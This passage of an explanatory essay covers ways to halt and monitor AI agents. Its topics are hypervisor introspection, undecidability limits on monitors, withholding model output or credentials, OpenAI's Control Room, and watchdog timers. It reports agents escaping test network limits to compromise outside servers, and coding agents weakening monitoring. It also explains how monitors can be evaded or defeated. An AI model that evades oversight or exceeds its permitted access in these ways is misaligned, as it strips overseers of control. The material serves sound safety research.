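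Moving a monitor below the operating system makes what it reads harder to interpret. Inside the operating system, it can request the kernel's list of running processes, with their names and owners. From below, it can read only the bytes scattered through memory that make up that list. Engineers call this difference the semantic gap. For example, to check whether anyone has altered the running copy of a server's remote-login program, the monitor can get any page of memory from the hypervisor, but it first has to work out which pages hold the program and which parts of it are currently on disk.

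Livewire interpreted the raw memory with a tool that programmers use to examine Linux after a crash. The tool combined the memory with a description of how that particular kernel arranges its data to determine, for example, which processes were running. Monitoring a different operating system requires a different description.

With that translation in place, the checks were short, most under 50 lines of code. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had developed some of them by running Livewire inside the system it was monitoring. For those checks, moving outside added little to what the monitor could observe, but it meant that software inside the system could no longer switch the monitor off.

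One check compared the list of processes reported by the virtual machine's own tools with the processes Livewire found in memory. Intruders often alter those tools to hide their programs, so any process missing from the tools' list was a sign of tampering. Another check protected sensitive parts of the kernel's memory from changes, and it blocked every kernel backdoor (a hidden way back in for an intruder) in the tests. Checks of this kind caused no measurable slowdown as long as nothing triggered them. However, the attacks came from public sources, so they were not designed to get past Livewire.

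Introspection protects the monitor's code from the target system, but the target still writes much of what the monitor reads, so a more determined opponent could exploit the translation. If an intruder rearranges the kernel's data, the monitor may keep reading a structure that the kernel no longer uses and find nothing wrong. Garfinkel and Rosenblum call this problem fundamental to their approach and say they only tried to "raise the bar". They also treat everything read from the virtual machine as tainted, since malformed data could crash the monitor or give an intruder control of it. Livewire therefore ran the translation in a separate process with few privileges.

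The actuator benefits more clearly, because the hypervisor could suspend the virtual machine, which also let Livewire fail closed. When a protected event occurred, the virtual machine stayed suspended until the monitor allowed it to continue, so a monitor crash did not expose the protected parts.

For an AI agent, translating memory into processes and files is only the first step. The operator might learn from it that the harness deleted a customer database, but not whether an employee had asked for the deletion.

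### The regress

Each of these halts is only as sound as the layer below it. The step counter works only if the harness does, SIGKILL works only if the kernel does, and suspending a virtual machine works only if the hypervisor does. The hypervisor in turn depends on the firmware and the chip. An operator who moves the halt down a layer therefore replaces one assumption with another.

Livewire's hypervisor was a commercial product that ran as a program on a laptop with ordinary Linux, and its monitor ran as processes on that same host system. The monitor was safe from the Linux inside the virtual machine only if the host Linux was secure. Garfinkel and Rosenblum recognised this risk and suggested using a hypervisor with no network software of its own, or turning off the host's network software.

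A software halt can be trustworthy even though it depends on lower layers that could also be doubted, because the target can't influence every layer equally well. The layers end at the power supply, and lower ones generally offer less for the software above to exploit. A kernel has to let programs share files, devices and network connections under complicated rules, while a hypervisor mostly has to keep virtual machines apart. Garfinkel and Rosenblum cite two research hypervisors of about 30,000 lines each, roughly a tenth of the code that NASA examined in Toyota's engine computer. People have a much better chance of checking a program of that size thoroughly.

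A monitor that runs below the system it watches can still fail or be compromised. Drivers for many devices make a hypervisor larger, and Garfinkel and Rosenblum suspected that its errors would most likely be in those drivers. The hooks that a monitor needs add more code to the hypervisor, the layer that must not fail. Some weaknesses also affect more than one layer. Programs on one chip can leak information to each other, and a corrupted compiler could plant the same flaw in the kernel and the hypervisor.

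In practice, an operator ends the regress by settling on a layer that people can examine and the target can hardly affect. SIGKILL from another account may be enough for an agent running without administrator privileges on a well-maintained kernel, but it isn't enough for an agent skilled at finding kernel flaws.

### The case for staying inside

A monitor inside the target system can use information that an outside monitor can't easily get. A check in the harness can directly read the proposed action, the instruction that led to it and the files it would change. A monitor on the network has access only to the traffic. Garfinkel and Rosenblum note that an attacker can shape this traffic so that its effect on the computer is hard to work out.

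An inside check can also act sooner. The harness can block a deletion before it happens, while a monitor that inspects the server once a minute may detect it only after the records are gone. The inside check also needs no second machine and no description of the kernel's memory that someone has to keep up to date.

This is enough to protect against many accidents. If OpenClaw's harness had required Yue to click before each deletion, the rule would have been in code, where compaction could not have removed it, and her inbox would probably have been safe. But as the Toyota case shows, a check inside the system protects only against accidents that leave the check itself working.

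It also assumes that the target isn't looking for a way past the check. This has become harder to defend, because recent models have looked for ways around limits within their reach. OpenAI found this with a model built for long tasks while using it internally.

The company in the running example can use both kinds of protection. The harness can refuse large deletions immediately, while a process under a separate account, or the hypervisor, can end the container. If the harness's check fails, some large deletions won't be refused immediately, but the operator can still stop the agent.

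## What self-reference proves about oversight

The monitors described so far watch the agent while it runs. A monitor that instead read each program beforehand and reported whether it would ever do harm could keep harmful programs from running at all. But computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot work out, shows that no such monitor can be right about every program. Some researchers have drawn the much stronger conclusion that nobody could contain a sufficiently advanced AI.

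### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every possible case. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, known as the halting problem, is undecidable. Many cases are easy, such as a program that prints one line and ends. Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but no amount of waiting can prove that it never will.

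Even a short program can be hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. There is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a test run of any practical length would show nothing wrong.

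In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs compute. Under Rice's theorem, a property of programs is undecidable if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and if some programs have it and others don't. One such property is whether a program ever outputs a command to delete the customer database. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is under 1,000 lines long, because that depends on the program's text and can be settled by counting the lines.

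### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a monitor M can read the code of any program and always returns either "safe" or "harmful". Someone then writes a program D that works in three steps:

1. Obtain a copy of D's own code.
2. Run M on that code.
3. If M returns "safe", delete the customer database. If M returns "harmful", sit idle.

If M's verdict on D is "safe", D deletes the database, and if the verdict is "harmful", D does nothing, so the verdict is wrong either way. M could avoid the error only by never returning a verdict on D, but then it would not be the monitor described. Turing's result follows in the same way, from a program that runs forever if the verdict is "halts" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever".

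The first step looks circular, since D's code would seem to need a complete copy of itself inside it. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that it doesn't. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, state the theorem this way: for any program m with two inputs, there is a program m* such that

m*(x) = m(m*, x)

m* does whatever m would do if its first input were the code of m*. Such a program can be built in two parts. Part A writes the text of part B into memory. Part B reads that text and can easily reconstruct part A from it, because A is only an instruction to write that text. B then joins the two to get the code of the whole program, which neither part contained.

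Franco and Gershenson use the theorem to show that every algorithm that labels AI agents safe or unsafe mislabels at least one agent. That agent needs no intelligence or motive, but it has to be tailored to the algorithm. A second monitor could easily label D correctly by running M to find out what D will do, though someone could then write another program to defeat the second monitor. Every monitor therefore makes mistakes, but there is no program that all monitors mislabel.

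### The argument that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied these results to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the most gifted people. The 2021 journal version has the same proof but a slightly narrower conclusion, that "total containment" is impossible in principle.

The harming problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. The control problem is to let a program run if and only if it will not harm humans. The harming problem is undecidable because a procedure that solved it would also solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then harms people. The new program harms people exactly when T halts, so deciding whether it is harmful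 would also decide whether T halts.

To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues have to assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, so judging the machine would mean judging every program.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem to show that containment is undecidable. A machine could leak a secret by writing it into memory and then erasing it, even if the secret never appeared in the output. Containment would then depend partly on how a machine computes, which Rice's theorem does not cover, so Fox concludes that the decidability of containment is an open question. The direct proof from the halting problem doesn't use Rice's theorem, but it assumes that running T is harmless in itself, which might be false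 under Fox's broader view of containment. The dispute makes little practical difference, since Fox also expects containment to turn out undecidable.

### Particular programs, refusals and finite machines

A more practical objection is that an operator doesn't need to judge every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof, and engineers can likewise prove things about particular programs, especially those they have written with proof in mind.

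CSER also replied that designers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary programs. That reply is less convincing now, because the agent in the running example writes and runs code as part of its job. Giving the agent a list of approved tools does not help much if the list includes an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. Franco and Gershenson point out that the agent can then run any program by passing it to the interpreter as data, without using an unapproved tool. The operator can still reason about particular programs, namely the ones around the agent. Proving that the kernel keeps a container away from the database is more realistic than proving something about all the code an agent might write.

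Another objection is that a monitor can reject any program it cannot show to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Their impossibility result depends largely on the second condition, since a monitor that rejects every program never lets a harmful one through, although it is useless. A more useful monitor might accept only programs in a restricted language, in which every loop has a fixed limit and no command can reach the database. It would reject D at no loss to the company.

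Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that never clears a harmful program must also fail to clear infinitely many harmless ones, and shows how to write one. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does harm only if it finds one. Since a correct checker can never accept such a certificate, the search never ends, so the program is harmless but the checker never clears it. The program need only be slightly longer than the checker's code. Pérez-Acle argues that operators should care whether the list of programs the checker clears includes every program they are obliged to run and none that they must refuse. Such a list can exist even when no checker can sort all programs correctly.

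Alfonseca and colleagues concede in the journal version that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero, but they don't distinguish between clearing a harmful program and refusing a harmless one. A monitor that is free to refuse programs can, in principle, reduce the number of harmful ones it clears to zero by refusing more often.

The last objection is that real computers are finite, whereas Turing's proof allows unlimited time and memory. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it returns to an earlier state and receives no new input, it will repeat itself forever. A monitor could therefore run any program until it stopped, did harm or repeated itself, and would always reach the right verdict. But one gigabyte of memory is 8 billion bits, which allows 2 to the power of 8 billion states, and nobody can search through that many.

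Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, shows that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe. In the worst case, however, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for the hardest of these problems. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for agents with limited memory and running time, even when the monitor has a full description of the agent.

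The question becomes undecidable again when it covers all finite systems at once. Gumbau Mezquita derives this from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. For any machine, one can write a logical statement that describes a complete run ending in a halt. A finite structure satisfying that statement exists exactly when the machine halts. A general method for deciding whether some finite structure satisfies a given statement would therefore solve the halting problem.

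The company has only one server, but it may need an answer that covers other systems too because, as Gumbau Mezquita argues, an AI able to rewrite itself could turn into any of them. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate issued before the agent changed its own code. It matters less if the operator limits what the agent may change, or stops it for a new check after each change. Gumbau Mezquita says both approaches avoid parts of the problem, with trade-offs. The hardness results also concern the worst case, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that they do not make every safety requirement intractable.

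### What separation changes

If the company moved M to another server, the agent couldn't tamper with it, but the contradiction would remain because D never tampers with M. D only runs a copy of M's code, which it can do anywhere. Several other measures remove the contradiction, and a separate server makes some of them easier.

One protection is secrecy. If the agent has no access to M's code or verdicts, it cannot construct D on purpose. M would still misjudge D if someone wrote it, but that is unlikely to happen by chance. This protection lasts only while both the code and the verdicts stay secret.

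M could also use randomness. Suppose M flips fresh coins each time it runs and returns "safe" for D with probability p. D runs its own copy of M, with separate coin flips, so D deletes the database with probability p. M is right if it returns "safe" and D sits idle, or if it returns "harmful" and D deletes the database. The probability that M is right is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

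which is never more than one half. M is no longer certain to be wrong, but about D it does no better than a coin toss. Pérez-Acle shows that this limit is general. If a randomised checker were right at least two-thirds of the time about every program, someone could convert it into an ordinary checker that was always right, which is impossible.

Giving the monitor more computing power than D works better. If D may run for at most T steps, a monitor with more time can run D for T steps and observe the result. D cannot learn the verdict and then contradict it, because it would have to complete the monitor's whole run within its own T steps.

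A monitor that is always right cannot judge every program in much less time than the program may run. Pérez-Acle proves this with a version of D that has a time limit. The program passes its own code to the monitor and does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives with time to spare is wrong. A monitor that is always right must therefore spend about as many steps on this program as the time limit allows, up to a constant factor on an ordinary computer. Writing down a limit of a trillion steps takes only 40 bits, so a monitor may need around a trillion steps to judge a program of a few lines. Similarly, a monitor that is always right about programs using m bits of memory needs roughly m bits or more itself.

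In the worst case, then, predicting what a long computation will do takes about as much computation as running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no damage. Most programs are easier to predict. A person doesn't have to run a loop a trillion times to see that it only adds numbers. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem seldom arises by chance and comes instead from programs designed to cause it. How reassuring that is depends on whether the agent might design such a program.

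The simplest way around the problem is to judge acts as they occur. A monitor that controls access to the database doesn't have to predict what D will do. It can deny the request when D tries to delete the records. Because D has already made the request by then, it has no later step in which to do the opposite of what the monitor decided. The monitor has to sit between D and the database and recognise the request as harmful, and no theorem about self-reference rules out either.

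### Forcing a halt

The halting problem concerns whether a program would eventually stop on its own. An operator can stop the program without knowing the answer. The kernel can end a process with SIGKILL however much longer the process would have run. A timer that ends every job after an hour guarantees that every job halts, including D, without analyzing what the jobs do.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a guarantee of halting into the AI itself. A language model does a fixed amount of work for each piece of text it produces, so each step is certain to end. But an agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. The proposed solution is a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The paper also describes a filter that checks each model output with a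 judge function and replaces any rejected output with a harmless dummy.

They argue that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, so that people could in principle check for it, but does not make an AI aligned with what people want. Decidability also requires a limit on the inputs. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some machine for n steps, and misbehaves if the machine has stopped by then. The program halts for every n, but whether it ever misbehaves depends on whether the machine ever stops, which is the halting problem. If the inputs have a fixed length of L bits, the question is decidable, but an exhaustive check has to cover all 2ᴸ of them.

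The judge function is a larger gap. Melo and colleagues assume that someone can supply it, though they call defining it the main practical difficulty. For the company's agent, it would have to distinguish a harmful deletion from one that a customer had requested. The counter is easy to define, but its effectiveness depends on where it runs. A counter in the harness has the weaknesses of the 500-step limit described earlier, while a counter on another server can withdraw the agent's access to the model whatever state the harness is in. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the AI a goal that penalises it for running too long. This would put the halt back inside the target system, since it would work only if the AI had acquired that goal.

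### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

A monitor that judges acts as they occur also has limits. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can intervene only by ending the run. The monitor must judge each run without knowing what else the program might have done. It cannot allow a violation on the grounds that later steps may correct it, because the run might end before those steps occur. It must also detect any violation within a finite number of steps.

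Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Roughly, a safety property requires that nothing bad has happened yet. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. After a read, the monitor ends the run at the program's first attempt to send.

The monitor can't enforce a rule that a customer who pays must eventually receive the service. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Ending the seller's program wouldn't help the customer either. The monitor also can't enforce rules about the flow of information because, like noninterference, they depend on comparing one run with others. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program has read a secret file,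 but it will then stop some harmless runs too.

Some safety properties are also beyond a monitor that can only end the program, because the monitor must be able to prevent a violation as well as observe it. Suppose the rule is that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. The monitor can easily detect a violation, but it can't prevent one by ending the program, because the clock keeps running. It can enforce a limit on the number of program steps, because a program that has ended takes no more steps. Monitors that can also insert or suppress individual actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

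Schneider's result also assumes that the target cannot alter the monitor and that the monitor receives a correct and complete record of the target's steps. A log written by the harness may be incorrect or incomplete.

### Systems that vouch for themselves

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, limits how far an agent, however capable, can prove its own reasoning sound, so such proofs may not fill the gap if an outside monitor can't certify every agent. The theorem applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving proofs, that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

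Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends the limit to single statements. If such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, because it could then prove every statement, including false ones.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence in any case. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent, so an operator would learn nothing from such a proof.

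Checking an agent from outside does not guarantee success where self-checking fails. A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is consistent, but the proof is only as trustworthy as the stronger system, which can't establish its own consistency either. An outside checker may also have faulty code or false information about the agent, and the limits on analyzing arbitrary programs apply to it wherever it runs.

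Gumbau Mezquita makes a related argument about using one general AI to supervise another. To verify everything the first AI might do, the supervisor would have to be just as general, so its own reliability would be equally hard to certify, and adding a third AI to supervise the second would only repeat the problem. The argument doesn't apply to a timer connected to a power relay, because neither part has to understand what the AI might do, and people can inspect both thoroughly.

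## Halting from another host or across the network

A timer and a relay can stop an agent without analyzing its behavior, but only if the agent can't interfere with them. The company could move its halt mechanism to a second host, another computer on the network. An agent that took control of its own server's kernel would then have no control over the program that issues the halt order. But the second host can't stop the agent directly, because its kernel can't end a process on another machine. A halt order sent over the network works only if some program on the agent's server carries it out.

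The way around this is to withhold something the agent needs, at a place where the agent doesn't run. The target system then doesn't have to receive or obey an order.

### What an operator can withhold

The company's agent needs little from outside its server, because its model runs on AI chips in the same server as the harness. Before the company could withhold the model's output, it would have to move the model to another server, where the harness would request each piece of text over the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends separating the model from the harness, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Companies that rent a model from a supplier already have this separation.

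| What the operator withholds | Where the refusal happens | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The servers that run the model | The agent's choice of further actions | The harness and every program the agent has already started |
| Credentials | Each service that checks them, such as the customer database | Actions that need those services | The model, the harness and any work on files the agent already has |
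| Network access | A switch or firewall outside the agent's server | Traffic to and from other machines | Everything on the server, including a model on its own chips |
| Computing resources | The cloud provider's or data centre's management system | Every program on the machine that the operator takes away | Copies and programs on other machines |

Suppose the agent has written a script that is now deleting old customer records one at a time. Withholding model output does not stop the script, because it runs without the model. Revoking the database password stops the script the next time it logs in, but a connection that is already open may last until the database closes it. Cutting the server's network connection stops the script if the database is on another machine. If the database is on the same server, the company has to shut down the whole machine, which also interrupts any other work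 running there.

Another advantage of withholding model output is that the operator doesn't have to know where the harness is. If copies of the harness are running on five machines and the operator has found only one, denying output to the agent's account cuts all five off from the model. This works only as long as the harness has no other source of model output. As Nguyen points out, it can switch to another company's model, and someone may also have copied the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

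How quickly a revoked credential stops working depends on how services check it. If a service checks with the issuer every time, revocation takes effect at once, but the service depends on the issuer being available. If the service instead checks a signature and expiry time carried in the credential, it can keep working when the issuer is down, but a revoked credential remains valid until it expires. Short-lived credentials, which the NCSC also recommends, limit that period.

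Operators often withhold more than one thing. Security monitoring at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a testing system, and staff found that an agent had submitted a malicious code change to a public software project. They stopped all related evaluations, which ended the jobs already running, and disabled internal access, which made it harder for anyone to start another by mistake.

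### How Control Room stops a job

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026. In September, its staff had needed about two and a half hours to end a research run by hand, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers all research jobs that use a model's output, including training, evaluation and data processing. It does not cover ChatGPT or other public services, which have their own shutdown tools. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how the system works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's own code registers with Control Room and names an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe. The job then receives an identifier, which it attaches to every request. The inference engine runs the model only if Control Room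 confirms that the job still has permission. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped, and the engine refuses the job at its next check.

One identifier can cover several models and engines, so a single revocation applies to all of them. The job's own code keeps running after the stop and may keep sending requests. This hardly matters for a training experiment, which can't progress without output from the model, but it matters more if the job has started programs that can finish their work without a model.

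The job takes part in its own control only by registering and by attaching its identifier to its requests. A job that does neither gets no output and so stops itself, which brings the arrangement close to one-sided dependence. The engine must reliably match each request to the job that sent it, because a job that could use another's identifier could keep getting output after its own was marked as stopped.

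### Why the check is in the inference engine

Researchers write and run the job code, and many teams change it often. If each team had to build its own stop check, the halt would depend on every team getting it right. As an invented example, suppose 200 teams each have a 99% chance of writing a working check, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all 200 checks work is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the company instead needs only five such checks, one in each of five engines, the chance is about 95%. OpenAI's reasoning is similar. Raj reports that requests reach the models through a small number of centralised and uniform code paths.

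Fewer paths also make it easier to meet two of Anderson's requirements, that the mechanism is small enough to analyse and that every request goes through it. The second is harder to maintain. A researcher could write a faster engine and leave out the permission check, and Control Room could not halt any job using that engine. OpenAI runs continuous checks for engines that bypass or disable the system, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. CIOL adds that the company has published no independent assessment showing that every bypass is closed.

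### The 35-second delay and failing closed

A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because Control Room caches permissions, storing recent answers and reusing them for a while. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the volume of traffic makes caching necessary. A job that makes 100 requests a second would need 3,500 fresh checks in 35 seconds, but only one if a stored permission lasted that long.

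Storing permissions can delay a halt, because the system may act on a permission that is out of date. If permissions last L seconds and a stop order arrives just after the system has stored one, the job can continue for nearly L seconds. For orders that arrive at random moments, the average delay is L/2. If L is 35, that is 17.5 seconds, long enough for an agent to issue several commands.

OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Checking with Control Room on every request would remove the delay, but every job would then stop whenever the connection failed, even for a second. Stored permissions let some jobs continue through a short fault. Another option is to send each stop order to all the engines immediately and keep the expiry time as a fallback in case the order gets lost.

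OpenAI says Control Room fails closed, so engines deny every request while it is down, whether an error or an attacker caused the outage. CIOL reports that, at the time of the announcement, the rule already covered research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

This rule protects against a missing answer from Control Room but not a wrong one. If Control Room is running normally but lists a job as active after someone has ordered the job to stop, the engine will keep serving it. The rule also lets a single fault halt research across the company. That gives engineers a strong reason to keep Control Room running, but it also gives researchers with a deadline a reason to want to bypass the rule.

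### What Control Room shares with the jobs

The inference engine both serves the job and enforces the halt, and it has to process whatever text the job sends. Its code is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the Control Room service, the network between them and the system that verifies who may order or cancel a stop. A flaw in the engine could defeat the halt even if the Control Room servers were secure. OpenAI built the Control Room service to keep working when other systems fail, which helps with accidents elsewhere, but the halt still depends on the engine.

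The halt also lacks organisational independence, because one company writes the jobs, runs Control Room and decides when to use it. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system to stop a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

Shared code is a newer problem, because AI agents now do some of the engineering. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring systems during ordinary engineering work, and that agents in several other cases launched workloads with monitoring off. None of these cases involved Control Room. But if agents can change the inference engine's code, the permission check is only as safe as the review of those changes. Similarly, an agent that helps maintain a separate host could weaken its controls without having to break into it.

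### Cutting the network as well

An operator may need to do more than withhold a model's output, because a job's programs can keep running after it loses its model. The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. It advises operators to make sure they can always "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately, as quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this can include restricting the agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as stopping its own processes.

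Each measure stops something the others don't. Ending the container stops the deletion script, but not a program that the agent started on another machine. Cutting the agent's network access also leaves that program running, but the program can no longer receive instructions from the agent or send anything back. Withholding the model's output stops new decisions from reaching either machine.

The order of these steps also matters. If the company cuts all of the server's connections first, its command to end the container can't get through, and the script will keep deleting local files until someone goes to the server and stops it. The company could end the container first, but that leaves the network open a little longer. Or it could block all traffic except commands from one management host, but the agent might also use that connection.

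According to DIGIT, the NCSC considers an isolated, disconnected environment the most robust choice for particularly risky work. An agent there can't reach other organisations, even if it is halted late. But a remote operator can't reach the agent either, so the halt mechanism has to be on site or have its own connection.

### Separate hosts on a shared network

On 11 December 2024, a program meant to improve monitoring took down OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains how. The company runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of servers managed by Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the cluster, and a data plane, which runs the services. The new program collected measurements about the control plane. Its settings caused every server to send the control plane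 resource-intensive requests, and each request used more resources in larger clusters. The control plane failed under the load in most of the large clusters.

Engineers identified the cause within minutes. They had to remove the program, but the command had to go through the control plane, which was too busy to accept it. They simultaneously reduced the size of clusters, blocked network access to the administrative interfaces and added capacity until they regained enough control to delete the program. The first cluster recovered about 80 minutes after customers first noticed trouble, and the last one three hours later.

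The monitoring program was in effect a target system that prevented its own halt. It did this by sending the control plane's machines more requests than they could handle. It had no goal and didn't need to get into those machines. One-sided dependence failed even though the hosts were separate, and an AI agent that ran a badly written program could unintentionally cause the same failure.

Customers lost service for a related reason. Programs in the data plane could mostly run without the control plane, but they needed it to look up one another's network addresses. Cached addresses kept the services working for a while, which hid the fault as engineers kept installing the program on more clusters.

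OpenAI's planned remedies included emergency access to the control plane under any circumstances, which would help with a halt, and letting the data plane run longer without the control plane. The second change is good for customers, but it means programs keep running when the system that manages them has failed. Control Room applies the opposite rule to research jobs. An engineer can't fully satisfy both aims for the same job.

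On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. The servers that direct users to Facebook's addresses lost contact with the data centres, so they automatically stopped advertising themselves to the rest of the internet. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours. Engineers couldn't repair the equipment remotely because the connection they would have used was down, and the outage had disabled many of their internal tools. The company sent people to the data centres, where security precautions slowed them down.

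A stop command sent over that network would also have failed to arrive. A halt based on permission would have stopped every job whose permission server was across a broken link, whether or not anyone wanted the job to stop.

### Agents that got past network limits

Neither outage involved anything trying to get past a barrier. In July 2026, however, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got round the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026), they compromised dozens of servers, gained full administrative access to one machine and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI said that the agents were pursuing their assigned cybersecurity challenges and treated the restrictions as obstacles, and that they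 had not developed goals of their own.

CIOL attributes the escape to weaknesses in shared research infrastructure. An operator who separates an agent from the internet therefore has to account for every service on the agent's side of the boundary that has its own outside connection. A halt has to account for these services too, because blocking traffic from the agent's server doesn't isolate an agent that can act through another machine, and the operator may not know which machine that is.

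OpenAI responded by withholding model output. It paused its most advanced models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Nobody had to trace the agents from machine to machine first. But the pause stopped runs in which nothing had gone wrong, and OpenAI then had to review the workloads one by one before restoring them. It says its tighter security as a whole has caused great cost and delay to its research.

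By October, OpenAI had built offline environments for training and testing these models, and had used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that those models found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. These findings count against treating any network boundary as permanent, because a boundary that held against one model may not hold against the next.

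### The channel between the halt and the target

Moving the halt mechanism to another host removes the agent's most direct means of interference. An agent with full control of its own server can't use that control to end the monitor's process, fill its memory or alter its kernel. If the agent's server crashes, the monitor keeps working.

But the monitor still reads the harness's logs, so the company hasn't gained any evidential independence. The two hosts also usually share a network, a login system and administrators. If one administrator's password opens both servers, separating them doesn't protect the monitor from an agent that obtains the password.

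Separation also makes halting depend on the channel between the two hosts, which can fail while the agent keeps running. When the monitor and the agent share a server, the kernel delivers the signal that ends the agent, and if the kernel stops working, so does the agent.

If the agent needs regularly renewed permission to run, cutting the channel halts it, as with the "continue" signal on a wire. Permission also handles delay better than a stop command does. A stop command that takes ten minutes to arrive lets the agent run for ten extra minutes, whereas a permission that expires L seconds after Control Room issues it lets the agent run for at most L seconds after the last one was issued, however slow the network is. This limit holds only if the engine measures the time with a clock the agent can't adjust.

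Impersonation is more dangerous for a system based on permission, because a forged permission can keep a dangerous agent running, while a forged stop command causes an unwanted and disruptive halt. The engine therefore has to verify that each permission comes from the real permission server and that it is new, because an old one would otherwise work again. A cryptographic signature on a message that includes the time can establish both. The company has to keep the signing key somewhere the agent can't reach.

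## Halting from separate hardware

A second host is a complete computer with its own operating system, user accounts and network connections, and an agent might find a way in through any of them. A device that only stops another machine can be much simpler. Some of these devices can't run programs at all, while others are small computers on a card or inside a chip.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a circuit that counts down and resets the processor if it reaches zero. Each signal from the software restarts the countdown. Suppose the countdown lasts two seconds and the harness signals once a second. If the harness freezes, the circuit resets the processor two seconds after the last signal, whatever caused the freeze.

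Many processors have a built-in watchdog that counts the ticks of the processor's own clock. If that clock stops, the software and the countdown both stop, so no reset occurs. If the clock runs at half speed, the two-second limit becomes four seconds. A watchdog with its own oscillator keeps time in both cases. Moving the watchdog to a separate chip can also remove the settings that let software lengthen the countdown or switch it off. Castro and Liskov wanted a physical switch to prevent such changes.

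A separate clock doesn't help if a faulty program keeps sending the signal. In Toyota's engine software, the routine that signalled the watchdog could keep running after most of the tasks had stopped. A program can also get stuck in a loop that contains the signalling instruction. A windowed watchdog catches some of these faults because it resets the processor if a signal arrives too early or too late. Other watchdogs require the software to pass several checkpoints in the right order, or to answer a question that changes each time.

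All of these tests concern whether the program is running as its programmers wrote it, so a harness that steadily deletes the wrong customer's records can pass them. The company could make a better halt from the same circuit by having the operator's console send the signal instead of the harness. An ordinary reset lets the agent start again, but if the counter also opens a power relay that must be closed by hand, the agent stays off until someone closes it.

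### What a separate processor removes

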